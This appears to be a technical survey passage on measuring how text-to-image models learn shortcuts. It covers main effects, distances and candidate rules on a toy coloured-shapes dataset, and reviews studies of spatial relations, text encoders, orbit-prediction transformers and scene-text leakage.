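The shapes dataset has only four different captions. Suppose a model trained at $q=0.95$ always draws the right shape. It draws the shape in red at the following invented rates, and in blue otherwise.

| | "circle" | "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| "blue" | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A word's main effect is its influence averaged over all settings of the other words. If $r$ is the share of red pictures, with the initials of the two words as subscripts, the main effects are

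$$E_{\text{colour}}=\tfrac12\big[(r_{RC}-r_{BC})+(r_{RT}-r_{BT})\big]=\tfrac12(0.39+0.39)=0.39$$

$$E_{\text{shape}}=\tfrac12\big[(r_{RC}-r_{RT})+(r_{BC}-r_{BT})\big]=\tfrac12(0.59+0.59)=0.59$$

Under the true rule, they would be 1 and 0. With two words, these numbers equal the Shapley values for replaced words.

The interaction is the colour word's influence on circles minus its influence on triangles. Here it is $0.39-0.39=0$, so each word shifts the colour by the same amount whatever the other word is. Under the mixed rule in which triangles are always blue, both main effects are 0.5 and the interaction is 1. Changing one word at a time would misrepresent that rule. Starting from "a red circle", either change turns the shape blue, so both words seem to control the colour completely. Starting from "a blue triangle", neither change affects the colour.

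Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With 100 independent pictures per prompt, each main effect in the example has a standard error of about 0.035, but the interaction's is 0.07, so an interaction of 0.1 could easily be missed. The gap between the two main effects is exactly $r_{BC}-r_{RT}$, or 0.20, so only the two conflict prompts determine whether the shape word matters more than the colour word. Extra pictures are therefore most useful for those two prompts.

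A grid of four shapes and eight colours needs 32 prompts, or 3,200 pictures at 100 per prompt. The researcher can fit one effect per word, then look for prompts whose rates differ from the sum of their words' effects. If the planted correlation covers only part of the grid, these prompts should cluster there.

### One model, two distances

For a single prompt $c$, the total variation distance between the model and the true rule is

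$$\mathrm{TV}(c)=\frac12\sum_a\big|p_\theta(a\mid c)-p^*(a\mid c)\big|$$

where $a$ runs over the values the readout can return, here red and blue. The distance is 0 if the two rules produce the colours in the same proportions and 1 if they never produce the same colour. When the true rule allows only one colour, it equals the share of pictures in the wrong colour. In the example that is 0.01 for "a red circle" and "a blue triangle" and 0.60 for the two conflict prompts.

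An overall distance needs a weight $\pi(c)$ for each prompt:

$$D=\sum_c\pi(c)\,\mathrm{TV}(c)$$

On prompts that follow the training mix, 95 percent agree with the planted pattern, and the distance is $0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.60=0.0395$. On a uniform mix of the four prompts, half agree, and the distance is $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.60=0.305$. The same model therefore gets about 96 percent of the colours right on the training mix but under 70 percent on the uniform mix.

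The mix of prompts can even change which of two models looks better. A model that follows the true rule but gets the colour wrong 5 percent of the time on every prompt would have a distance of 0.05 on any mix. The model in the table has a smaller distance than that on the training mix but a much larger one on the uniform mix. The order switches once conflict prompts make up about 7 percent of the test.

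Weighting prompts by the training mix is the right way to estimate how often people will get the wrong colour, provided their prompts resemble the training captions. But it works poorly for finding out which rule the model learned, because the only prompts on which the rules disagree get little weight. Publishing the distance for each prompt lets readers apply their own weights.

Attributes that the true rule leaves random, such as position, need a baseline. Two finite samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance, so even a perfect model would have a measured distance above zero. The distance between two batches from the drawing program provides this baseline.

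### Comparing candidate rules

We can use the same distance to compare the model with any rule that predicts a rate for each prompt. The next table compares the model with the true rule and four alternatives. It lists each rule's predicted rates of red for the prompts red circle, red triangle, blue circle and blue triangle, in that order.

| Candidate rule | Predicted rates of red | Distance, training mix | Distance, uniform mix |
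|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.0395 | 0.305 |
| Shape-word shortcut | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.0295 | 0.205 |
| Triangles always blue | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0345 | 0.255 |
| Copies the training proportions for each shape | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0555 | 0.195 |
| Colour from the shape word 60% of the time, otherwise from the colour word | 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.0095 | 0.005 |

The last rule fits best by far, but its 60 percent was chosen to match the measured rates, so the good fit is weak evidence. Another rule fits just as well. Each word might add evidence for a colour, measured in log-odds:

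$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=-4.60+4.19\,[\text{red}]+5.00\,[\text{circle}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the prompt contains the word and 0 otherwise. This formula reproduces all four rates. It describes a model that weighs both words for every picture, whereas under the 60 percent rule only one word determines each picture's colour.

New prompts can distinguish the two rules. Suppose the training data also contained squares, half of them red. For the prompt "a red square", the 60 percent rule predicts that $0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.70$ of the pictures will be red. The log-odds rule predicts 0.89, if the word "square" contributes half as much as "circle". With 100 pictures the standard error is below 0.05, so one batch would probably be enough to tell the rules apart. The researcher should write down both predictions before generating the pictures.

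Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fitted candidate rules in this way to small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In one of their tasks, every training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network predicts the next ball. A memorising rule $M$ assumes that the balls come from one of the urns used in training. A generalising rule $G$ allows for any urn. With $d$ as a distance between predictions and $h$ as the network, they compute

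$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

which is 0 if the network matches $G$ and 1 if it matches $M$. Networks trained on more urns moved towards the generalising rule. At intermediate numbers of urns, longer training moved them back towards memorising. A weighted average of the two rules, with only three fitted constants, predicted the networks' outputs closely, including in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting.

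For the shapes model, with the true rule in place of $G$ and the shape-word shortcut in place of $M$, the relative distance is 0.6 on both mixes, because prompts on which the two rules agree add the same amount to both distances and cancel out. But a relative distance can hide that neither rule fits. A model that drew everything purple would score 0.5, as if it were halfway between the two rules, so the absolute distances are still necessary.

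The best-fitting rule can also change during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a network with four candidate rules. Each rule either memorises or generalises, and uses either single symbols or adjacent pairs. The training loss levels off near the loss of some of these rules before falling again.

### Ambiguous examples for language models

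Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used this ability to test which of two rules a model tends to follow. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. Such a prompt corresponds to $q=1$.

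They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each rule's accuracy, like the shortcut rate, is the share of the model's answers that match the rule's predictions. In their film and restaurant example, the answers followed sentiment 92.4 percent of the time. Both versions of GPT-3 generally followed sentiment over features such as length or final punctuation. On sentence-pair tasks, the original version tended to follow shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions tended to give the intended label. For toxic comments, neither version clearly followed one feature over the other.

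Si and colleagues also tried to make the models use the other feature. Adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic" to the film and restaurant prompt raised the share of topic answers from 7.6 to 98.9 percent. Changing the examples had less effect. When they replaced half the examples with ones that only the alternative feature explained, the instruction-trained version's average accuracy on that feature across tasks rose from 30.5 to 51.6 percent. The default feature then matched the label in only half of the examples, no better than chance, so the remaining preference for it must have come from earlier training. A pretrained image generator could have a similar preference for yellow bananas, which a few hundred pictures of blue ones might not remove.

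The result for toxic comments has several possible explanations, because with only two possible labels, a model that guessed or followed some third feature would agree with each rule about 50 percent of the time.

The LessWrong forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* extends the design to 37 features of text. In one experiment, a small language model learned to separate Spanish code from English prose, and then sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. The post gives each feature a strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature will win and by how much. When one pair was left out of the fit to test the rule on new cases, the strengths predicted its winner 92.4 percent of the time for fine-tuned models. Still, the author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the post's many conclusions is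 wrong.

The exceptions suggest a further control. A model trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. For the shapes dataset, the equivalent control is a second model trained on mostly blue circles and red triangles. If the shape word had almost no effect on colour in that model, "the shape word outweighs the colour word" would be too general a description of the first model.

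### Fitting a formula to a model of orbits

When the outputs are numbers, the rule can be a formula. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. From the past positions of the planets and their sun, it predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravitation had produced every orbit:

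$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and planet and $r$ is the distance between them.

To find out whether the model had learned this law, they trained it further to output the size of the force, using about 9,000 systems with one planet each. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this five times, each time on a different sample of 1,000 predictions, and got five different formulas. One was

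$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all. As a control, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, with the same weights. A simpler explanation is that no short formula fits the model's predictions well, so the search returned a different poor fit for each sample. Either way, the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas are probably not rules the model uses. Refitting a rule on new samples is a useful check for image models too.

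Another objection is that the extra training may have damaged what it was meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and found that this training led the network to discard changing quantities, such as distance and speed, and rely on constants such as mass. This is consistent with the five formulas above, three of which contain only a mass. When they left the network unchanged and fitted a linear readout to its internal values, they could recover the inverse-square pattern. They report correlations above 0.90 with such readouts, compared with about 0.05 after further training. A linear readout shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to predict orbits.

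Design choices also affect which law a network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simplified orbits and varied how many past positions the network could read. With two positions, the researchers could recover the force from the network's internal values almost exactly ($R^2$ about 0.999), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they could recover the dimensions better than the force, as if the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve. The networks that read more positions also predicted the orbits more accurately, so a smaller prediction error doesn't mean that a model is closer to the law that produced the data.

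The four-prompt table avoids the problem of further training because it only requires samples from the finished model. Like the orbit study, though, it depends on good candidate rules, since a researcher has to specify a rule before testing for it, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

### Finding the cause of a difference

A distance of 0.305 has several possible causes, and each has its own check.

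| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The data fit both rules, or barely separate them | Retrain with more conflicting captions, up to $q=0.5$ | The shape word's effect shrinks |
| The text encoder loses or mixes information | Retrain with a look-up table as the encoder | The shape word's effect disappears |
| Too little training or too small a network | Test later checkpoints and larger networks | Errors on conflict prompts fall |
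| Copying | Compare wrong pictures with their nearest training pictures | They match more often than chance allows |
| Guidance | Repeat the table at $w=0$ and several higher values | The effects change with $w$ |
| Readout error | Label pictures by hand for each prompt | The corrected rates move towards the true rule |

Readout error is the easiest to rule out. A readout would have to misread 60 percent of blue circles to produce the whole error on "a blue circle", and labeling a few dozen samples by hand would reveal that.

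Guidance can have a large effect. Suppose the rates in the table come from $w=0$ and the empty prompt reproduces the training mix. The idealised formula then predicts that at $w=1$ only 11 percent of blue circles come out red, and that the main effects become 0.89 for the colour word and 0.10 for the shape word. The same network would seem to follow mainly the shape word at $w=0$ but look nearly correct at $w=1$. Guidance hides the shortcut here, but it can also create errors, as it did in Zhang, Courville and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs.

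Wang and colleagues changed the encoder and the network's size separately, which illustrates two other causes. With a look-up table that marked word order, their largest model arranged the two shapes correctly in 84 percent of samples. Without the marks, this fell to 21 percent, although the model still drew the right colours and shapes about as often. A much smaller network with the marks arranged the shapes correctly in only 9 percent of samples, and often got colours and shapes wrong too. An encoder that loses one kind of information may therefore damage only one attribute, while a lack of capacity is more likely to damage them all. This is only a rough guide, because an undertrained model can also get one attribute right before another, as happened with Park and colleagues' small blue circles.

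Copying is hard to test on the shapes dataset as it stands. At $q=0.95$, 10,000 training pictures include about 4,750 red circles, but there are only 2,025 possible positions. About 90 percent of possible red circles therefore occur in training, so almost any red circle the model draws will match a training picture. Leaving some positions out of training would make the test informative.

The error can have several causes at once. If changing $q$ to 0.5 removes only half the error, the correlation explains part of it and the other checks are still worth running.

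### Different influences and equal outputs

Token influences that differ from what the true rule suggests don't prove that a model learned a shortcut. Wang and colleagues' T5 model made little use of the relation words' own vectors, yet on ordinary prompts it arranged the shapes correctly about as often as the look-up version did. A shape word can also legitimately influence colour when the prompt doesn't name a colour. Proving a shortcut requires showing that the model gets complete, familiar prompts wrong in the way the shortcut predicts.

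Equal outputs don't prove that two models follow the same rule. On one familiar form of caption, Wang and colleagues' look-up model arranged the shapes correctly in 84 percent of samples and their T5 model in 81 percent. When the researchers added "the" before the second object, the look-up model was correct in 86 percent of samples and the T5 model in 50 percent.

Vafa and colleagues found a related case in models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The models nearly always predicted a legal next move, which seems to require knowing the board. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the models often placed pieces wrongly, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. A test that only checks whether moves are legal can't distinguish a model that tracks the whole board from one that tracks just enough of it to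 predict legal moves.

A general objection is that any finite set of tests fits more than one rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, give the example of a model that seems to label texts by whether they contain the word "lizard". Even if it is right on every test, its rule might be "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test includes. Asking the model to state its rule wouldn't settle this. Sherburn et al. trained GPT-3 to follow ten such rules with over 90 percent accuracy, and it failed to state the rule correctly in any of 200 attempts.

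They respond by claiming less. They count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of held-out inputs, including altered ones, such as inputs with misspelt words. They suggest a standard of at least 90 percent accuracy on kinds of alteration left out of training. For the shapes model, such a claim would need to specify the prompts, the checkpoint, the guidance setting and the largest error. An example might be that for the four captions, at the final checkpoint and $w=0$, the 60 percent rule predicts the rate of red to within 0.05. This claim would not cover the prompt "a blue circle on a table" or the mechanism inside the network.

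The objection is much weaker against the finding that the model departs from the true rule. The true rule never permits a red shape for "a blue circle", but the model draws one 60 percent of the time, so the true rule is not one of the countless rules that fit the four measured rates. Once the researcher has ruled out readout error, testing more prompts cannot reverse that result for this model and these settings.

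## Spatial relations: the procedure on toy models and on pretrained ones

The dataset of red and blue shapes is invented, but Wang and colleagues followed most of the same steps with real models. They wrote a program that draws two shapes, trained networks on its output, scored the pictures, masked words in the prompt, traced how the networks arrange the shapes, and then changed the wording.

### Two shapes and eight relations

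The program picks two different shapes from a circle, a square and a triangle. It draws one in red and the other in blue, at random positions on a grey background 128 pixels wide. It uses the positions to work out whether the first shape is above, below, left or right of the second, or in one of the four diagonal directions. It then writes a caption such as "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle", choosing among several phrasings and leaving out each colour word half the time. If the shapes overlap, the caption says which one is in front. The training set has 10,000 pictures.

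Even this carefully designed program produces skewed data. One shape counts as directly above another only if their centres are within 5 pixels horizontally. A rough calculation from the drawing code suggests about 10 percent of the captions describe the four straight relations and nearly two thirds describe diagonal ones. The test prompts use all eight relations equally often.

The colours could be a bigger problem. According to the paper, the program always draws the first-named shape in red and the second in blue. Word order then predicts colour perfectly, as at $q=1$, so a model could ignore the colour words. The test prompts should expose such a model, because some name the blue shape first, as in "blue triangle is to the upper left of red square". The main models matched colours to shapes correctly in over 80 percent of pictures, so they probably either learned the colour words anyway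 or trained on pictures with both colour orders.

The networks are diffusion transformers modelled on PixArt, an open-source image generator. They divide the picture into 64 patches, and each patch receives information from the prompt through cross-attention. The largest version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues trained three networks, each with a different way of encoding the prompt: a look-up table of fixed random vectors that also mark word order, T5, and CLIP. They sampled at a guidance scale of 4.5, which usually corresponds to $w=3.5$ in the notation used earlier, so the results describe the models under fairly strong guidance.

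A picture passes the relation test only if it contains both requested objects in the correct arrangement. The main criterion is loose. For "above", the first shape only has to be more than 8 pixels higher than the second, even if it is also well to one side. A model that drew the right objects but always put the first one at the upper left would therefore pass for "above", "left" and "upper left", or 37.5 percent of the time.

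The look-up and T5 models were about equally accurate on captions in the training format. Most failures there were pictures with a missing or wrong object. When both objects were right, each model arranged them correctly more than 98 percent of the time.

### How each model finds the layout

Wang and colleagues sorted more than ten million attention maps by type of patch and type of word. In the look-up model, two attention heads stood out.

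Head 8 in layer 2 connects the relation words with positions in the picture. For "above", it gives high weights to patches at the top and smaller weights to patches further down. This pattern is already present at the first denoising step, when the picture is pure noise. The pattern for "below and to the right" is the sum of those for "below" and "right". The head then adds a tag to the patches where the first shape should go. Head 3 in layer 4, which is most active a few steps later, lets the tagged patches attend to the matching shape word.

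To check that the heads work in sequence, Wang and colleagues fed the first head's output straight into the second, together with the position codes. Patches attended to "square" when they carried the tag and hardly did without it.

They also cut each head off from the words it reads. Removing the relation words from the first head lowered relation accuracy from 67 to 33 percent, about what a model that ignored the relation would score. Removing the shape words from the second head lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 percent. Other heads had little effect in either test. The model therefore depends almost entirely on the first head for the layout, but it must have other ways to get the shapes.

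The same search found no clear relation head in the T5 model. Masking the relation words, the colour words or the filler had similarly little effect. Masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15 percent, and masking the second lowered it by 50 percent.

The 50 percent drop is weaker evidence than it seems. Masking the second shape word lowered shape accuracy by about as much, and a picture without the second shape fails the relation test automatically. Better evidence comes from the vector itself. Wang and colleagues treated the vector that T5 gives the second shape word as a sum of four parts, apart from a constant:

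$$v^*=v_{\text{shape 2}}+v_{\text{colour 2}}+v_{\text{shape 1}}+v_{\text{relation}}$$

They estimated each part by comparing the vectors across many prompts. The relation alone accounted for 12.1 percent of the variation in T5's output. After the image network's own first processing of the text, the relation's share rose to 21.3 percent, while the second shape's share fell from 37.5 to 14.9 percent. Training therefore made the relation more prominent in the vector of a shape word.

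They then edited that vector. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they changed the vector of "square" to

$$v'=v^*-v_{\text{lower left}}+3\,v_{\text{lower right}}$$

and the circle moved to the lower right, while the shapes and colours stayed the same. This shows that the T5 model can take the layout from the second shape word. The factor of 3 makes the new relation stronger than an ordinary prompt would, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on this information at its normal strength.

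Once they knew where to look, Wang and colleagues found one or two heads that turn the relation part of this vector into a gradient across the picture. So the last stage resembles the look-up model's, but the information comes through a different word.

### One extra word

These results don't show whether the T5 model has learned the wrong rule, so Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the captions' wording without changing their meaning. The table gives relation accuracy for five forms of caption. Only the first form matches the training captions. The last column is the first shape's position minus the second's, in pixels, averaged over all eight relations, and should be close to zero.

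| Caption | Look-up | T5 | CLIP | Average offset, T5 (across, down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square is above blue circle | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.759 | −0.8, −0.5 |
| red square is above the blue circle | 0.862 | 0.498 | 0.782 | −33.7, −24.9 |
| red square above blue circle | 0.823 | 0.608 | 0.762 | −4.5, −16.6 |
| red square above the blue circle | 0.842 | 0.400 | 0.768 | −35.1, −37.0 |
| the red square is above the blue circle | 0.833 | 0.529 | 0.794 | −18.4, −20.7 |

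Each number is an average over 50 pictures for each of 264 prompts, so sampling error is negligible. Like the T5 model discussed earlier, two smaller T5 models scored lower when "the" came before the second shape, dropping from 0.810 to 0.487 and from 0.854 to 0.521.

With the extra "the", the T5 model drew the right shapes in the right colours in 89 percent of pictures, up from 82 percent. But it arranged only 56 percent of those pictures correctly. For "red square above the blue circle" the figure was 43 percent, not far above the 37.5 percent that a model would get if it ignored the relation.

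Wang and colleagues' explanation is that "the" changes the vector T5 gives the second shape word in a way that partly resembles the effect of a different relation. When they compared the relation head's pattern with the ideal gradient, the similarity was −0.98 without "the", which is nearly perfect apart from the reversed sign, and 0.45 with it.

The direction of the error is less certain. They write that the extra word pushes the first shape to the lower left, but under the sign convention in their scoring code, the offsets in the table point to the upper left. A stronger test would be to subtract the average change due to "the" from the vector and see whether the correct arrangement returns.

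By itself, the masking result shows only that the model gets the same information from a different part of the caption. Taking the layout from a shape word is not in itself a fault, since the CLIP model's accuracy held up in all five forms of caption even though it too is most sensitive to the second shape word and hardly affected when the relation words are masked.

The failure with "the" does show a shortcut. During training, the relation words and the relation part of the shape word's vector always agreed. With the extra word they no longer agree, and the T5 model uses the vector. Replacing a colour word with a synonym also badly damaged the T5 model's layouts while leaving the objects nearly intact, even though a colour word doesn't affect position under the true rule.

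The test may be unfair, because "the" never came before a shape in training. But the look-up model had the same training captions and passed, and the T5 model's errors lean in one direction instead of scattering. The gap in training still limits the conclusion. The misleading cue comes from the encoder and wasn't planted in the captions, so training captions with more varied filler might be enough to remove the shortcut.

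### The same tests on a pretrained model

Wang and colleagues also applied their tools to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model. They had little to analyze, because only 8 of 30 object pairs gave better than trivial accuracy for both the objects and their relation. Some objects tended to appear on the left regardless of the prompt.

Masking words in PixArt-Sigma's most successful prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", showed that most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. This is closer to the toy look-up model than to the toy T5 model, even though PixArt-Sigma uses a T5 encoder. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single prompt, chosen for its high accuracy. The search for relation heads found three. The methods therefore carried over from the toy models, but the T5 model's way of carrying spatial information may not have.

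Many pretrained models handle spatial relations poorly. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tested 23 image models on 1,230 long prompts on topics such as position, layout and occlusion, and found that the harder kinds of spatial reasoning were still a main weakness. This makes masking less informative, because removing a word can't much worsen a layout the model already gets wrong.

### Prompts reduced to words and their order

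*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, by Nurit Spingarn, Noa Cohen and colleagues, tests larger models by replacing each word's vector with the averaged version described earlier, which encodes the word and its position but nothing about the other words in the prompt. In "a white box on a black box", for example, neither vector for "box" encodes that box's colour.

They tried these position-tagged vectors on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 without retraining the models. The table gives GenEval scores in percent, first with the full vectors and then with the position-tagged ones.

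| Model | Relative position | Two objects | Colours on the right objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 27.8, then 23.8 | 82.6, then 77.5 | 52.0, then 49.8 | 66.0, then 63.9 |
| FLUX.1 | 31.6, then 36.3 | 90.4, then 88.8 | 54.8, then 55.1 | 70.4, then 70.7 |
| FLUX.2 | 62.4, then 55.8 | 92.7, then 58.9 | 66.8, then 49.5 | 82.3, then 71.3 |

For Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the position-tagged vectors worked about as well as the full ones. The changes in relative position are small enough to be noise, since each figure is based on about 500 pictures. FLUX.2, however, lost 11 points overall with them and often failed to draw both objects, so the best of the three models also made the most use of context.

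Spingarn and colleagues also had Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compare pairs of pictures. On the GenEval prompts, it rated the position-tagged version at least as good in 69 percent of cases for Stable Diffusion 3, 74 percent for FLUX.1 and 67 percent for FLUX.2. These figures include ties, which can hide a one-sided result. For FLUX.2, Gemma-3 rated the full version better in 33 percent of cases and the position-tagged version better in only 3 percent. When 25 people compared pictures for 30 of the prompts, they saw no clear difference for 60 percent of them, preferred the full version for 25 percent and preferred the position-tagged version for 14 percent.

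Older models that use a U-Net, a convolutional network, instead of a transformer couldn't use the position-tagged vectors. On another set of prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 did at least as well with them as without them in only 0.2 percent of cases, and Stable Diffusion XL in 4 percent.

### Why the toy model and the large models seem to disagree

The T5 toy model took the layout from context stored in a shape word, but FLUX.1, which relies mostly on T5, apparently does not need that context. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

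The two experiments test different things. Spingarn and colleagues removed the context, while the word "the" left it in place and made it misleading. A model may work out a layout from the words alone and still follow misleading context. FLUX-schnell, a version of FLUX.1, seems to do something similar. Its position-tagged vectors worked well, but Kaplan and colleagues found that it drew the wrong kind of bat when "baseball" had altered the vector for "bat".

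The breadth of the training data probably matters too. The toy model trained on captions with one basic structure, so the relation was always in the same part of the same word's vector. Large models train on captions with varied filler words and sentence structure, which makes any single part of a contextual vector a less reliable guide to the relation than the words themselves. Retraining the toy T5 model with varied filler would test this.

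The choice of encoder explains less. If T5 were the cause, FLUX.1, which uses it, should have lost accuracy without context, but it didn't. The damage was greatest in FLUX.2, whose encoder is the language model Qwen3. How the image network uses the encoder may still matter. FLUX updates the text vectors as the picture forms, so it can combine words itself. The toy models, like the older U-Net models, only read fixed text vectors.

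Finally, Wang and colleagues scored images by measuring coordinates, while Gemma-3 gave an overall preference. This difference matters most for an experiment that Spingarn and colleagues modelled on Wang's. They trained a small diffusion transformer and a small U-Net on 10,000 pictures of coloured shapes, with T5 as the encoder and captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". With position-tagged vectors, the transformer did at least as well as with full vectors in 67.56 percent of comparisons, and the U-Net did so in 26.27 percent.

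The comparison between the two networks is informative, but 67.56 percent is not strong evidence that the transformer kept the layout. If the full vectors always gave a correct picture and the judge never made a mistake, the position-tagged version would be right about two thirds of the time, while placing the two shapes at random would be right half the time. A judge that overlooked some swapped shapes would inflate the 67.56 percent figure. Measuring coordinates on these pictures would show whether the small transformer can do without context.

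CLIP scores would not help measure whether an image shows the right spatial relation. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) describes a test that reversed the spatial relation in captions of real pictures and compared each picture with both versions. CLIP rated the wrong caption higher 66 percent of the time, but the average difference was tiny, so CLIP was mostly insensitive to the relation. Spingarn and colleagues report nearly equal CLIP scores for FLUX.1 on GenEval, 33.7 with the full vectors and 33.6 with the position-tagged ones, but these scores are almost no evidence about layout. The GenEval position scores are better evidence because they come from detected objects, despite the detector errors described earlier.

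The most likely explanation seems to be the difference between removing context and making it misleading, combined with the breadth of training. A toy model can show that a T5-based generator can learn this shortcut, but finding out whether a particular large model has learned it requires testing that model on prompts that differ only in filler.

### Learned associations without a known program

Researchers who look for shortcuts in large models have to put something else in place of the ground-truth rule.

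Huberman and colleagues use the literal meaning of the prompt. They study contextual contradictions, in which one part of a prompt conflicts with something the model associates with another part. In their example of a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the model associates the animals with night, which contradicts midday. These prompts work much like conflict prompts, except that the researchers infer the association instead of planting it.

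GPT-4o rated how well each picture matched its prompt, on a scale from 20 to 100. FLUX averaged 93.5 on simple prompts and 57.2 on 40 contradictory ones, and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 57.5 on the contradictory ones. The gap alone doesn't prove that competing associations caused the lower scores, because contradictory prompts also describe rare scenes, which a model might draw badly anyway.

Changing the prompt during generation gives better evidence. Huberman and colleagues replaced "wolf" and "bat" with "dog" and "bird" for the early denoising steps, then switched back to the original prompt, and got a wolf and a bat in daylight. Only the animal words had changed, so those words had been affecting the time of day, which "midday" should have determined. When a language model chose such substitutes for all 40 contradictory prompts, the score for FLUX rose from 57.2 to 66.2. Many pictures were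 still wrong. Huberman and colleagues attributed 63 percent of these failures to poor substitutes and 33 percent to things the model could not draw anyway, such as an empty swimming pool.

*Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler standard, that every object in the prompt should appear in the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew tracks but no train for "rusty tracks with an old train". It drew both for "an old train with rusty tracks", and it could draw each object alone.

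The model's CLIP encoder lets each word take in information only from the words before it. In the failed prompt, the vector for "train" drew 1.11 times as much on "tracks" as on itself. With the order reversed, the vector for "tracks" drew 0.57 times as much on "train" as on itself. Tong and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents the two words too similarly, so the image network produces a picture of tracks alone.

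Two attention ratios can't establish this, but the repair supports it. The repair involved retraining one layer of the encoder to reduce the excess attention, leaving the image network unchanged, and using the original encoder as a contrast during guidance. The missing objects reappeared in many pictures, and people's ratings of how well the pictures matched the prompts rose from 1.86 to 3.60 out of 5. The automatic scores are less convincing. Over 30 prompts, the similarity between the prompt and a machine-written description of the picture rose only from 75.7 to 76.4. A direct count of pictures with a train would have been easier to interpret.

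Running the same test on unrelated objects would also help. If the second object disappeared just as often for the prompt "rusty tracks with an old lamp", word order would be a better explanation than a learned link between trains and tracks. Tong and colleagues used common sense to judge which objects go together and did not count how often they occurred together in the training data.

In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) extracted and counted about 50 million combinations of subject, verb and object from the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then collected human ratings of images generated from prompts such as "astronaut riding a horse" and "horse riding an astronaut". The ratings stand in for the true rule, and the caption counts show which associations the data contained.

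Among prompts whose reversed version never occurred in the captions, a tenfold increase in the prompt's own count raised the rating by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the reversed version occurred, its count had no clear effect. Instead, the rating fell as the prompt's object appeared more often as a subject elsewhere. In "ball chasing a dog", for instance, the object is "dog", which usually does the chasing. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models generalise poorly when objects almost always fill the same role.

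The evidence for competition between a prompt and its reversal is therefore mixed. When both versions occurred and the prompt was the more common one, a common reversal did lower ratings. Lovering and Pavlick also treated five ratings of the same picture as separate observations, which makes the effects look more certain than they are. In a later note, Lovering writes that newer training methods seem to have helped, but expects the underlying problem to persist in a milder form.

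*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard that requires no knowledge of the training data. If a prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it, those words should determine only the lettering. In one example, the prompt described a bus station with a sign reading "A brown leather suitcase by the door", and a suitcase appeared in the station.

They tested six models with 60 such additions, including objects, colours, lighting and visual styles. Each addition appeared in six prompts, with three wordings and two backgrounds. Software hid the lettering in each picture, and a vision-language model judged whether the described feature was present elsewhere. In matched pictures whose signs had a made-up word or neutral text, the feature never scored above the threshold for success. Human checkers found 97 percent of the positive judgements correct.

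Depending on the model, 71.7 to 98.3 percent of the additions affected the scene in at least one of the six pictures, with GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2 tied for the highest figure. Counting the best of six makes the effect look more frequent than it is in single pictures. If each picture had an independent 30 percent chance of showing the feature, it would still appear at least once for 88 percent of the additions. The average scores, which ranged from 0.38 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, are more informative. The two commercial models usually wrote the words correctly in the pictures that showed the strongest effects, so poor lettering can't explain the result.

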